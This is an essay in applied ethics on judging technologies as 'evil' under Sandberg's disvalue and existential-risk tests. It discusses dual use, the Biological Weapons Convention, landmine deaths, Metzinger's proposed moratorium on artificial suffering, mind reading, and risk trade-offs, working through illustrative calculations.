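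Lin's example has no benefit at all, which makes it the extreme case of Sandberg's phrase "without commensurate benefits". Few technologies are like that. Lin added "any device here" to his example, apparently meaning Dvorsky's whole list, although Dvorsky thought many of the entries had very good uses. *Technology and Evil* (Brian Martin, 2019) lists tools of torture and execution, such as thumb cuffs, electroshock batons and gallows, which come closer to having no benefit. But the list also includes leg shackles, and a manufacturer could say that they restrain violent prisoners.

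### Judging the act of developing

Sandberg's tests can answer the neutrality argument without relying on Winner or Lin. The argument is that because artefacts can't do wrong, only users can, but this leaves out the people who design, fund, build, publish or sell a technology before anyone uses it. If a man leaves a loaded gun in a playground and a child fires it, the man has done wrong, even though the gun hasn't and perhaps the child hasn't either.

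*On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, a paper in the journal *Philósophos*, describes how people use the idea that artefacts are neutral to argue that nobody should stop the creation of new ones, because users are to blame for the consequences. That conclusion also depends on the premise that one person's misuse cancels another person's responsibility for making it possible.

The premise has some appeal when the person misusing the technology is an adult who acts freely. If a locksmith teaches a class and one of his pupils later burgles a house, few people would blame the locksmith. But people would blame him if the pupil had announced his plans in the first lesson. The burglary is the pupil's free act in both cases, so the locksmith's responsibility depends on how far he could foresee it. Sandberg's tests include that condition in the word "predictably".

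Discussions of dangerous science often already frame the question as a choice for the developer. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* defines its subject as the quandary of someone deciding whether to pursue a project that is likely to create new scientific knowledge or spread existing knowledge. Some nuclear physicists faced that quandary in the first half of the twentieth century, and it did not require them to decide whether an atom can be evil. They thought their knowledge might help deter war, but they feared that someone would use it in an unjustified attack.

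Winner gives another reason to look at this early stage. He argues that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technique, because money, equipment and habit soon fix their choices. A user twenty years later can refuse to take part, but usually can't make the technology go away.

So a defender of the tests can accept that technologies are morally neutral and read "this technology is evil" as shorthand for "it is wrong to develop this technology".

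### The two senses of dual use

It is easy to judge the people who develop a technology when all of its uses are bad. Most technologies also have good uses, and people call many of these "dual use", a term with two meanings. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use*, before 2001 it described technologies with both civilian and military uses, commonly in export control agreements. American export rules still follow this pattern, defining dual-use items as those with civilian applications and a potential use in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction, according to MIT MIx's *Dual-Use Readiness Model*. After 2001 the term also came to mean having both good and bad uses, following an experiment in Australia in which scientists trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals.

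The two senses don't match, as the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid (2007) show in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*. Most of the examples in this table are theirs.

| | Good purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Studying how an enemy could spread a pathogen, to protect people in a just war | Preparing a biological attack |
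| Civilian | Making mice infertile to prevent plagues of them | Releasing a pathogen to sell more of the drug that treats it |

Sandberg's tests concern harm and benefit, so "dual use" should refer here to good and bad uses rather than civilian and military ones. Under these tests, a civilian company that released a pathogen for profit would have no defence, while a military laboratory might have a good defence.

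Miller and Selgelid write that the dual-use dilemma usually faces people who mean well. The Australian scientists wanted to control a pest, but their results might also help a terrorist make a vaccine-resistant strain of smallpox. The dilemma arises because the original users, who first do the research, can't control the secondary users, who put the results to some other purpose.

Miller and Selgelid begin with a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and the freedom to seek it are valuable in themselves as well as useful. But they hold that research is impermissible when its ultimate purpose is to stockpile or use biological weapons. Such weapons inevitably strike civilians, and their effects are hard to predict or control. For research with better aims, they conclude in their 2008 book of the same title that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for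 harmful misuse is great. They don't infer that the law should forbid everything that is wrong, which fits the limited scope of Sandberg's tests.

### Narrowing the category

If a technology is dual use whenever somebody could do harm with it, nearly everything is dual use. *Google "Toaster Laser"*, a letter in Issues in Science and Technology, remarks that even a toaster can have a military application, and asks how anyone could control access to hazardous technology if all technology were dual use.

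In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, the philosopher John Forge (2009) proposes that an item should count as dual use only if its misuse is sufficiently likely, not merely possible. An item meets this threshold if there is a sufficiently high *risk* that somebody will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great *threat* that somebody will use it in an improvised weapon. A threat requires a group that intends to use the item this way.

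Under this definition, the same object can be dual use in some circumstances and not in others. Forge gives the example of a pair of scissors, which is dual use from airport security until its owner leaves baggage claim. Ammonium nitrate is an ordinary fertiliser, but Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply because people can make bombs with it.

Miller's later chapter *Concept of Dual Use* (2018) adds a threshold of scale. He prefers a definition in which the harmful purpose either involves weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or aims at large-scale harm by other means. He doesn't require weapons, because some dangerous research on pathogens needn't involve making one.

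The thresholds for likelihood and scale of harm each exclude cases that the other would let in. People hurt each other with scissors every day, so misuse is very likely, but it never harms many people at once. Someone might imagine a way to kill millions with a toaster, but nobody is likely to do it. A technology that exceeds both thresholds deserves the attention of a regulator or an ethics committee.

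The threshold of scale, however, can miss a cheap weapon that kills one person at a time. Such a weapon might never be used in a large-scale attack, but it can kill a great many people over the years, as landmines have. Miller's definition would still cover it because it is a weapon, but would not cover a non-weapon with the same pattern of harm, such as a tracking device that helped thousands of separate stalkers. The disvalue test would cover the device because it counts total harm.

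Thresholds also only identify the cases in which someone should compare the harm with the benefit. They don't settle whether anyone should develop the technology.

### Forge on weapons research

Forge's definition excludes anything whose primary purpose is to develop weapons, because he doesn't think weapons research has a good side to weigh against the harm. He treats all weapons innovation as bad, including friendly states' work on their own defence, because it provides the means to harm. In the 2009 paper he calls this an unargued assumption and says he has defended it elsewhere. His later books include *Designed to Kill: The Case against Weapons Research* (Rappert and Selgelid, *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, 2013).

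One objection is that some weapons protect people. A missile that can only shoot down bombers is a means to harm aircrews, but it might save a city. Forge observes that a government that fails to control the supply of an object today can try again tomorrow, but once people know how to make a weapon, they know it for all time. This partly answers the objection, because a design that serves a just defender this year may serve an aggressor in thirty years. That is a reason to count the harms of weapons research over a much longer period than the war that prompted it, but it doesn't show that the harms always outweigh the benefits.

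Forge explains that people who think doing harm is much worse than failing to prevent it will class more technologies as simply bad, while consequentialists, who balance the harm against the good, will class more as dual use. Sandberg is a consequentialist, and under his tests the missile is another mixed case, whereas Forge thinks the purpose of the work is enough to decide the case.

### Choosing the level of description

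How we name a technology can also change our judgement of it. Dvorsky's list includes weaponised nanotechnology, but he could have listed the whole field of nanotechnology or one branch of it.

| Description | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Possibly an end to scarcity and a cleaner environment | Some branches are dangerous |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Machines that copy themselves could do large jobs cheaply | Copying may get out of control |
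| Weaponised nanotechnology | Perhaps deterrence | Harm is the purpose |

Few people would condemn the whole field or defend its weapons. The self-replicating branch is harder to judge, and it overlaps with the weapons but doesn't include all of them. The weapons Sandberg adds to Dvorsky's example include "smart poisons" that creep up on their victims, and these might not need to copy themselves.

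Forge gives a real example with the same structure. A technique for spraying bacteria that control gypsy moths can also spray anthrax, because the two bacteria are very similar. The technique has both a good use and a terrible one if we describe it as a way to spray bacteria, but it is a weapon if we describe it as a way to spray anthrax.

People can reach almost any verdict on a technology if they are free to choose how to describe it. A manufacturer can describe a nerve gas as a product of chemistry, which has done a great deal of good. A campaigner can condemn "nanotechnology that kills everyone", which is trivially evil because the description includes the harm.

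Describing a technology too broadly can hide a part of it that does more harm than good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology as a whole would do 100 units of good and 60 of harm, and that its weapons account for 2 units of the good and 50 of the harm.

- With the weapons, the field is worth 100 − 60 = 40.
- Without them, it is worth 98 − 10 = 88.

The field has a large net benefit with or without the weapons, so judging it as a whole would permit them. But people would be foolish to accept the weapons if they could have the rest of the field without them. The benefits of a broad field should count in favour of a dangerous part only if people can't get those benefits without that part.

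Separating the two may be hard. If other people could build half of the weapons from civilian knowledge alone, giving up the weapons programme would prevent only 25 of the 50 units of harm, and the field would be worth 98 − 35 = 63, which is still better than 40. If all the weapons would follow no matter what anyone decided, the only choice would be between the whole field and nothing. Biologists face a similar question about whether they can work on mirror-image molecules without going on to create mirror-image organisms.

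This suggests that decision-makers can choose the level without favouring either side by judging whatever they can start or stop. Winner distinguishes the "yes or no" choice about adopting a technology from later choices about its features. A parliament that funds science may have to judge a whole field. A laboratory manager has to judge a project, and an engineer may have to judge whether a machine should be able to copy itself. They can reach different answers without contradicting one another.

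This leaves open who decides. Winner points out that the people involved in such decisions have unequal power and awareness of what is at stake. Developers usually describe their work first and have an interest in describing it broadly. A fairer procedure would let the people who bear the risk propose a narrower description and require developers to show which benefits they would lose by leaving out the dangerous part.

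### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

The drafters of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention faced the same difficulty in banning these weapons. Many dangerous microbes are also needed for vaccines and diagnosis, so banning the microbes themselves would have stopped useful medicine. A list of forbidden microbes would also have gone out of date as scientists made new ones.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep any biological agent or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers agents of any origin, including ones nobody has made yet. A vaccine laboratory can legally keep a few vials of a pathogen, but a tonne of it in a warehouse would almost certainly be illegal. A separate clause bans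 weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

The criterion resembles Sandberg's phrase "without commensurate benefits", since both allow for good uses. But under Article I the decision depends on what the agent is for, while Sandberg's tests compare harms with benefits.

| Case | Article I | Sandberg's tests |
|---|---|---|
| A state keeps a large stock of a pathogen for attack, and this deters a war that would have killed more people | Forbidden | Possibly acceptable |
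| A laboratory keeps a small amount for a minor improvement to a vaccine, with a substantial chance of a deadly escape | Allowed, if the purpose is genuine | Condemned |

Miller and Selgelid report that people have defended developing biological weapons in peacetime as a deterrent. Under the treaty this defence is irrelevant, because states have promised "never in any circumstances" to do what Article I forbids. An advantage of this absolute ban is that nobody has to estimate how many wars a stockpile would deter, and no government can use an optimistic estimate as an excuse.

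The word "justification" still requires some weighing. An inspector who says that a laboratory has more of a pathogen than its vaccine work justifies must have some idea of how much the work needs. But the inspector is comparing a quantity with a purpose, not the value of the vaccine with the danger to the public, so the criterion can't replace a test based on risk.

It also depends on judging purposes correctly, and "protective" is hard to define. Miller and Selgelid point out that the Convention doesn't formally distinguish civilian from military purposes and seems to allow military work if it is protective. Project Jefferson, a secret American biodefence project that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001, involved making a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax to reproduce Russian results. Someone who saw only the strain couldn't tell whether its makers meant to defend or attack.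 Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the Convention has no organisation to check that states comply.

### Judging a technology with its safeguards and users

In *Objectively evil technology*, Sandberg also recommends looking at systems larger than a single technology. He writes that a dangerous technology can be acceptable in responsible hands "if the responsibility is reliable enough".

This has some precedent, since Heyndels notes that some writers already use "technology" for a whole system of equipment and people. Martin also uses the word broadly, to include design, manufacture and the context of use. His examples show that the wider view can make a judgement harsher as well as more lenient, because an object that looks harmless by itself may be part of a system of repression.

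Sandberg's global surveillance state supports the wider view. The cameras and software would be the same under any government, but the risk of permanent tyranny would be lower if independent courts controlled them than if a ruler nobody could remove did. An estimate of that risk, such as the two percentage points supposed earlier, therefore applies to the equipment under a particular government.

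Governments change, though, and the equipment would outlast many of them. Suppose that the courts have a 1% chance each year of losing control of the system. The chance that they lose it at some point in fifty years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

Responsible use that seems dependable in any one year may be far too uncertain over the whole time people intend to keep a technology. Surveillance makes this problem worse because those who control it can use it to silence the critics who would have reported its misuse. A developer who appeals to safeguards therefore has to show that they will probably last, not just that they exist at launch.

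Safeguards can also do harm. Winner argues that the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command, even in a democracy, because anything looser would be too dangerous. He also cites Russell Ayres, who studied the legal effects of using recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. Ayres expected the danger of theft to create pressure to weaken the checks that courts and legislatures place on governments. Winner thought that workers and ordinary citizens might face covert surveillance, wiretapping and informers. These harms should count in judging the technology, because people wouldn't get the plutonium without them.

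Developers can also improve the system by changing the order in which its parts arrive, as Sandberg proposes with differential technology development. Suppose a risky technology carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year without a defence and 0.1% with one. The chance of catastrophe over the technology's first ten years is about 4.9% if the defence arrives ten years late, but about 1% if the defence arrives first. Developing the defence first therefore reduces the risk without requiring anyone to give up the technology.

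The main objection is that protective technologies are often dual use themselves. To defend people against a biological weapon, researchers need to know how the agent causes disease, how it escapes the immune system or resists drugs, and how somebody could spread it. Miller and Selgelid observe that a person who wanted to build the weapon would need the same knowledge. If the defensive research in the example had a 4% chance of giving an attacker the means to cause a catastrophe, that risk would cancel the whole gain. The problem also arises outside biology. *Dual use*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

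The objection is weaker against safeguards from which an attacker learns nothing. Better masks and cleaner indoor air protect people from many diseases, and developing them doesn't require making a disease worse. But an army with good masks can also release a pathogen at less risk to itself. Having a defence first makes the dangerous technology safer to develop only if the defence also reaches potential victims.

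## Disvalue: deaths, suffering and lost autonomy

Deaths are the easiest harm in the disvalue test to count. Sandberg illustrates the test with landmines and cars, which both kill people every day. Suffering is harder to measure, especially in machines that may feel nothing, and it isn't clear that losing autonomy is bad in itself.

### Counting the deaths from landmines and cars

Sandberg's figure of 15,000 to 20,000 landmine deaths a year, which he credits to the United Nations, almost certainly includes injuries. UN News' *Landmines still kill 20,000 yearly, despite moves toward elimination* (2007) made the same mistake, giving it as the number of people killed. But Landmine Monitor's *Landmine-UXO Casualties and Survivor Assistance* (2004), part of a yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, had estimated 15,000 to 20,000 new *casualties* a year, a term that includes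 the injured. That estimate allowed for unreported incidents, since the survey had found only 8,065 casualties for 2003. IRIN's *Spotlight on landmines* (2010), citing the UN Mine Action Centre, gives the same range for the number of people that mines and other explosives left over from war "kill or injure".

Of the 165,724 casualties the campaign has recorded since 1999, 47,904 (29%) died, according to Common Dreams. At that rate, Sandberg's range would mean about 4,300 to 5,800 deaths a year. Even that was probably too high for 2014, when he wrote, because recorded casualties had fallen to about 10 a day by then, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmine Monitor 2019 report*.

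It has risen again since. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 6,929 casualties for 2025. Of these, 1,955 died, 4,930 were injured and the fate of 44 is unknown, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*. By Sandberg's figures, traffic is 60 to 80 times as deadly as mines. If his figure of 1.2 million road deaths is still about right, the ratio for recorded deaths is now about 600.

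The total for 2025 covers more than factory-made landmines. It includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and 1,530 from improvised mines, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*. The total also misses some people. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) describes its figures as a minimum, and its count for Myanmar shows how much the figures depend on their sources. The count was 745 in June 2026, all from a single source, and 1,891 by November.

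The harm from mines seems significant, even though they cause about 2,000 deaths a year and traffic does more harm. The test also counts suffering, for which the injured matter more than the dead. Many survivors need artificial limbs and lifelong care, and Landmine Monitor estimated in 2004 that 300,000 to 400,000 survivors were alive. Civilians make up 84% of the casualties for 2025, and half of the civilians are children. Mines also keep farmers off their land and refugees away from their homes.

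Cars do far more harm than mines, and the harm is predictable, since anyone can foresee that next year's traffic will kill a great many people. A machine that killed 1.2 million people a year and had no benefits would be among the worst things anyone had ever made, so cars pass the test only because of their benefits. In a world of 8 billion people, about one person in 6,700 dies on the road each year. Most people behave as though a year of getting those 6,700 people to work and to hospital, and of bringing them their food, is worth one of their lives. Sandberg says only that "we might think" so. Even if cars pass, that doesn't excuse the deaths that better brakes or safer roads would prevent, because people could have the benefits without those deaths.

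If cars can pass with 1.2 million deaths, mines could pass with a much smaller benefit. The number of deaths alone doesn't settle the matter, so we also have to ask what mines are good for.

### The case for mines and the reply

Armies lay mines to slow an enemy. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 agreement that bans antipersonnel mines, citing the military threat from Russia. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine is still a party, but it uses mines against the Russian invasion and has tried to suspend the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow. Military analysts cited in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) thought leaving the treaty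 could help Ukraine slow Russian advances.

The benefit could be large if mines prevent a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minefield cuts the yearly chance of an invasion from 2% to 1%, and that the invasion would kill 100,000 people. The minefield then saves 1,000 expected lives a year, about half the number of mine deaths recorded worldwide in 2025. A border minefield that soldiers fence, map and later clear might also kill very few civilians. The worldwide toll is a poor guide to the harm from such a minefield, because so much of it comes from Myanmar's civil war, from Syria and from improvised devices.

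One answer comes from Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and doubts that the mines work. The Insider reports that she thinks the governments want to show voters they are doing something, and would do better to buy advanced equipment, because the war in Ukraine now revolves around drones and mines can't stop drones. Her argument is only partly convincing. Mines are meant to stop soldiers and vehicles, which still have to cross the ground, and Ukraine, which knows more about drone warfare than almost anyone, still lays mines and even drops some of them from drones. But Gabelnick is right to compare mines with other equipment the governments could buy. The benefit of a minefield is how much more it adds to a country's defence than the same money would if spent on something else, and that may be much less than the difference between a minefield and nothing.

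The other answer is that nobody can confine the harm to the war, because mines stay in the ground when the soldiers leave. In Syria, casualties rose by more than 50% in 2025, after the Assad government had fallen, because people were going home. In 2004, Landmine Monitor found that 40 of the 66 countries with new casualties had seen no active fighting during the period it studied. A government that promises to clear its minefields is also promising on behalf of later governments, and perhaps of an occupying army.

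Gabelnick goes further and wants all states to reject mines "under any circumstances". She points to Lebanon, which joined the treaty during a conflict. Her rule is stricter than the disvalue test, which would permit a minefield that saved enough lives. Like the absolute ban on biological weapons, her rule prevents governments from justifying their own weapons with optimistic estimates of what they achieve. Each exception may also make the next one easier. Polish officials have talked about exporting mines to allies, which gives some support to that worry.

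For mines as armies and militias have actually used them, the case under the disvalue test is strong. A well-kept minefield on the border of a threatened country is harder to condemn, and much depends on how likely it is to deter an invasion, which nobody can measure directly. (The harmful purpose of mines raises a separate question about intention.)

### Conscious machines

Conscious machines are harder to judge than mines because mine victims undoubtedly suffer, whereas it isn't known whether conscious machines would involve any victims.

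In a 2003 passage that Dvorsky quotes on Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to disabled infants. He imagines researchers asking for money to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study their development, and he expects that no ethics committee in a democracy would allow it. But the first machines to meet the minimum conditions for consciousness could be much like those infants. They would have all kinds of deficits and would experience them, but no one would represent them on any committee. Louie Helm, a futurist whom Dvorsky also quotes, thinks the first successful brain simulation would probably have "cripplingly unpleasant" experiences.

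The comparison shows how odd it would be to require permission for the infants but not for the machines. It is weaker evidence that the machines would suffer. Many people with cognitive disabilities live happy lives, so a deficit need not cause suffering. The imagined experiment is also wrong partly because it creates children in order to use them, which would be wrong even if they were content.

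Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, gives a fuller argument. He calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Put in order, his reasoning is:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, least of all when the increase could be dramatic and irrevocable.
2. Artificial consciousness could bring about an increase of that kind.
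3. There is no good theory of consciousness, or of what suffering would be in something other than a living body, so nobody can calculate the risk.
4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.
5. So there should be a ban, and during it people should pay for research that reduces their ignorance. Depending on what they learn, the ban could end early or continue after 2050.

The first premise is close to the disvalue test, with "very good reasons" in place of commensurate benefits. Metzinger also assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who weighs them equally could accept a weaker form of the premise, but would also want to know about the happiness of these machines.

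To support the second premise, he points out that conscious machines might one day outnumber people. He argues that evolution has already produced widespread suffering because a creature that can't escape a bad feeling has a strong motive to learn. Companies might find the same mechanism useful if it made their systems learn faster. This doesn't show that machines will suffer, but the premise requires only that they might, on a huge scale.

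The fourth premise is the weakest. People can invent incalculable risks without limit, and a rule against all of them would forbid almost any new research. Metzinger's risk needs something to set it apart from an idle fear. He offers the example of animals, in which physical processes did give rise to suffering, and an account of what a machine would need in order to suffer. It would have to

- be conscious,
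- have a conscious model of itself, so that the suffering is its own,
- have states that it wants to end, and
- experience those states as simply real, with no way to recognise them as products of its own processing and so step back from them.

Metzinger claims that each of the four conditions is necessary for suffering, but not that together they are sufficient. If he is right, engineers could prevent artificial suffering by reliably blocking any one of them. For instance, a conscious machine with no sense of self could not suffer. The disvalue test therefore needn't apply to all conscious machines, although Metzinger wants nobody to create even a rudimentary artificial self until people understand more.

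His argument also differs from Sandberg's test on prediction. Sandberg condemns what "predictably" increases suffering. Someone can foresee a risk without being able to say how large it is, as when they find an unmarked bottle in a laboratory and can't say how likely it is to contain poison. So it isn't enough for a developer to reply that an incalculable risk is by definition not predictable. But the increase in suffering must also be significant, and the test includes no way to judge that for a risk with no number attached.

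*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument is unsound and commits a category error. Nagataki, who reviewed the paper and largely agreed with it, takes the objection to be that Metzinger mixes factual assumptions with speculative ones, when a demand for real action needs more than concepts. This objection has some merit, since a ban of nearly thirty years would have real drawbacks and the suffering is hypothetical. But according to the paper's abstract, Metzinger argues that conscious machines "would bring about an explosion of human-like suffering". He argues only that they might, and he thinks their suffering could be very different from ours. Any argument about risk has to include some speculation, because the outcome is not yet known.

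*Operationalizing the Metzinger Moratorium*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that engineers may have to build systems that work in the same way as suffering ones, simply to make them robust. Metzinger's ban covers people who aim at consciousness or knowingly risk it. If the concern is sound, the danger could also come from people who do neither, and an inspector would need to recognise suffering from the design alone, which nobody yet knows how to do. Metzinger admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

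### Counting possible sufferers

One way to handle this ignorance is to put a number on it anyway. Suppose that a company runs a million copies of a system, and that a careful person gives a 5% chance to the idea that such systems suffer. The expected number of sufferers is

0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000

This is about seven times the number of mine casualties in 2025, which seems like a strong case under the disvalue test, although the calculation depends on several assumptions.

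The expected number of sufferers is 50,000 whether the copies suffer together or separately, but the likely outcomes are very different. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of suffering, the actual number would almost certainly be between 49,000 and 51,000. Copies of one system are alike, however, so probably either all of them suffer or none do. In that case, there is a 95% chance of no suffering and a 5% chance of a million sufferers. As with the reactor that would probably kill nobody, the disvalue test then applies only if it counts expected harm.

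The answer also depends heavily on the 5%. It falls to 5,000 at 0.5% and rises to 200,000 at 20%. Metzinger denies that anyone can calculate the risk at present, so he would presumably see the 5% as a guess. A guess can still be useful if the conclusion holds over the whole range of reasonable guesses, but here that range might be very wide.

Finally, the sum includes the number of sufferers but not how much they suffer. If each of the 50,000 felt one second of mild discomfort a day, the total would be less than 14 hours of discomfort a day. If they were always in agony, it would be 1.2 million hours of agony a day. Metzinger calls this the metric problem. Measuring suffering would require knowing its smallest unit, which he suggests is a single moment in which a system experiences a bad state as its own. One could begin by counting how often such moments occur, though he accepts that their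 intensity would also have to be measured. No one can yet detect these moments in a machine, and until someone can, comparing the 50,000 with the victims of landmines means very little.

The estimate can still help with a decision. If a company could block one of Metzinger's four conditions with little sacrifice, even a 0.5% chance that a million systems would suffer would be a good reason to do so, but that estimate would be a poor basis for closing down a whole field.

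### Autonomy and the correction of errors

Mind reading and brain hacking, the two entries on Dvorsky's list that threaten autonomy, might cause no pain. A person whose thoughts the police can read may never find out. Anyone using the disvalue test against such devices has to show that losing autonomy either is bad in itself or leads to other harms.

Sandberg has doubts about the first route because he suspects that Western philosophy makes too much of the independent individual who decides everything by an act of will. Real people are products of their brains and of the people around them, and outsiders shape their minds from birth through family, language and advertising. This makes it harder to say what a hacker takes away that upbringing had left intact, though it doesn't show that brain hacking is harmless.

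So Sandberg takes the second route, using an argument from the science-fiction writer David Brin. As Sandberg retells it, a society in which nobody can criticise or correct mistakes tends to become corrupt and inefficient, and increasingly serves the preferences of the group in charge. Eventually it works badly for nearly everyone and may well collapse. Technologies that silence criticism therefore do harm even if autonomy has no value of its own.

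Mind reading would be unusually good at silencing criticism. Suppose a clerk in a police state notices that the official harvest figures are false. Under ordinary surveillance he has to keep quiet, but he still knows, and he may tell someone when he gets the chance. If the state can read his thoughts, merely noticing is dangerous. The safest thing is to train himself not to look at the figures closely, and then the false figures go uncorrected until people go hungry. Dvorsky reported that Dutch scientists had used brain scans to work out which letter a person was looking at, which is far less than reading a clerk's suspicions at a distance.

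Sandberg adds that thought reading and mind control might also give everyone the same preferences, and that people who think alike make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose ten regions each have a 10% chance of adopting a disastrous farming policy. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If everyone thinks alike, the regions all fail or all succeed together, and the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10. The average number of failures is one in both cases, so a disvalue test that counted only failed harvests would rate them equally. But when all ten regions fail, there may be no one with food to share. The harm to autonomy may therefore be a matter for the existential-risk test.

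Mind reading might improve the correction of errors under rulers who wanted to hear bad news, because they would know what people really thought and wouldn't need a brave clerk to tell them about the harvest. But Brin's argument is about what happens when nobody can make rulers listen. Sandberg raises a different possibility, a group mind in which people remain partly individual and go on correcting one another. If that worked, the argument would not count against it.

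The argument strengthens the case against totalitarian mind reading, but it also does not cover small violations. An employer who secretly read one worker's mind would not bring down a society or make it noticeably more corrupt. Most people would still think he had wronged her, as with the secretly read diary. Explaining why requires the idea that autonomy or privacy matters in itself, which Sandberg doubts.

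### Being wrong about what matters

Sandberg's doubts about autonomy are part of his broader warning that people might be wrong about what has value, either by valuing something worthless or by overlooking something valuable.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried about the second mistake. According to Sandberg, he thought that enhancing human beings might damage a mysterious "Factor X" (which Sandberg interprets as a soul) that gives people their dignity but that few of them recognise. Bostrom rejects this argument but suggests that besides "loud" values such as the relief of suffering, there may be many "quiet values" that matter for dignity and are easy to overlook. A world without them could be very bad even if nobody in it suffered. Sandberg's example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are contented and shallow.

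Quiet values are easier to assess than Factor X because people can sometimes say what they are. Examples might include solemnity at a funeral and the patience it takes to learn an instrument. If a critic says that a drug would destroy people's capacity for grief, others can ask how it would do so and whether grief is worth keeping. They have nothing to examine if the critic says only that the drug would damage Factor X, an objection that could be made to any technology.

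Sandberg suggests that some values may be so quiet that people recognise them only after losing them. A technology that changes minds could prevent people from noticing the loss even then. If everyone took a drug that removed grief, a survey ten years later might find that nobody missed grief, but this wouldn't show whether they had lost something important.

One might conclude that the tests should be stricter. Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 2 units and has a 10% chance of destroying an unrecognised value worth 30. Its expected value is

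2 − 0.10 × 30 = −1

and nobody should develop it, although it is probably harmless. The trouble is that the same reasoning works in the other direction. The technology might also have a 10% chance of creating a value worth 30 that nobody has yet recognised, which would bring the total back to 2. When people know nothing about a value, they have no reason to think that a technology is likelier to destroy it than to create it.

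Uncertainty about loud values makes less difference than one might expect. Someone who gives a 5% chance to the idea that suffering doesn't matter should reduce their estimate of the expected harm of hell engineering by only a twentieth. Sandberg suspects most people would find it unlikely that happiness or autonomy is worthless, though he says they could be wrong.

So moral uncertainty doesn't support making the tests stricter in general. A loss that nobody can describe isn't predictable, so under Sandberg's wording it can't rule out a technology, though it can make a favourable verdict less certain. But if someone can name the value and explain how the technology would damage it, there is a reason to expect a loss without an equal reason to expect a gain. The case for caution is stronger if the loss would also be hard to notice or reverse, because people couldn't count on finding and correcting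 their mistake.

That is partly an argument for introducing such a technology gradually. If only some people take the drug at first, the others will still be able to grieve, and they can say whether their neighbours have lost anything. When people stop a technology because of something they don't yet understand, it makes sense to set a date to reconsider, as Metzinger does with 2050.

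## What benefit could make up for the risk

Sandberg exempts a technology from both tests if it brings commensurate benefits, though he admits that "commensurate" is tricky. *Objectively evil technology* gives no rule for applying the word, only two questions. Would it be worth doubling the risk from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to halve the risk from nuclear and biological weapons? Would a tiny risk of extinction from a physics experiment be worth knowledge that would last as long as humanity? Arithmetic helps a lot with the first question because both sides involve existential risks. In the second, the benefit is knowledge, so people also need a rule about which benefits count.

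### Trading one existential risk for another

Suppose that weapons have a 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, that superintelligence has a 3% chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that humanity escapes both is then 0.96 × 0.97, or about 93.1%, so the total risk is about 6.9%. The table compares this with a second pair of invented estimates.

| Weapons and superintelligence at the start | Total risk before the trade | Total risk after it |
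|---|---|---|
| 4% and 3% | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| 6% and 2% | 7.9% | 6.9% |

Somebody who believes the upper pair should refuse the trade, and somebody who believes the lower pair should take it. They differ by at most two percentage points on either risk, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. If w is the risk from weapons and s the risk from superintelligence, the totals are

before: w + s − ws

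after: w/2 + 2s − ws

The trade lowers the total exactly when w is more than twice s. So two people can agree on the principle and still disagree about the technology.

The comparison also depends on the period the estimates cover. Superintelligence might be dangerous mainly when people first build it, while weapons remain dangerous in every century. If the weapons risk is 4% per century and the trade permanently halves it, the total risk over five centuries falls from 20.9% to 15.0%, even though the trade raises the total risk over a single century.

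Existential catastrophes also differ in how bad they are. If a war would destroy 90% of the future's value, which is Greaves's threshold, and superintelligence would destroy all of it, the trade is worthwhile only if w is more than about 2.2 times s.

### A small risk for lasting knowledge

Now imagine an experiment that has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone and will otherwise answer a deep question in physics. The risk amounts to eight expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. Counting future people as well doesn't automatically condemn the experiment, because a longer future has more lives to lose but also more people who will know the answer. If p is the chance of extinction and the knowledge makes every life better by a fraction f, the experiment increases expected value when

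(1 − p) × (1 + f) > 1

When p is small, f must therefore be slightly larger than p, regardless of how many people there will be. An eighty-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so if p is one in a billion, learning what came before the Big Bang has to be worth about two and a half seconds of life to the average person. Many people would give up that much time to know.

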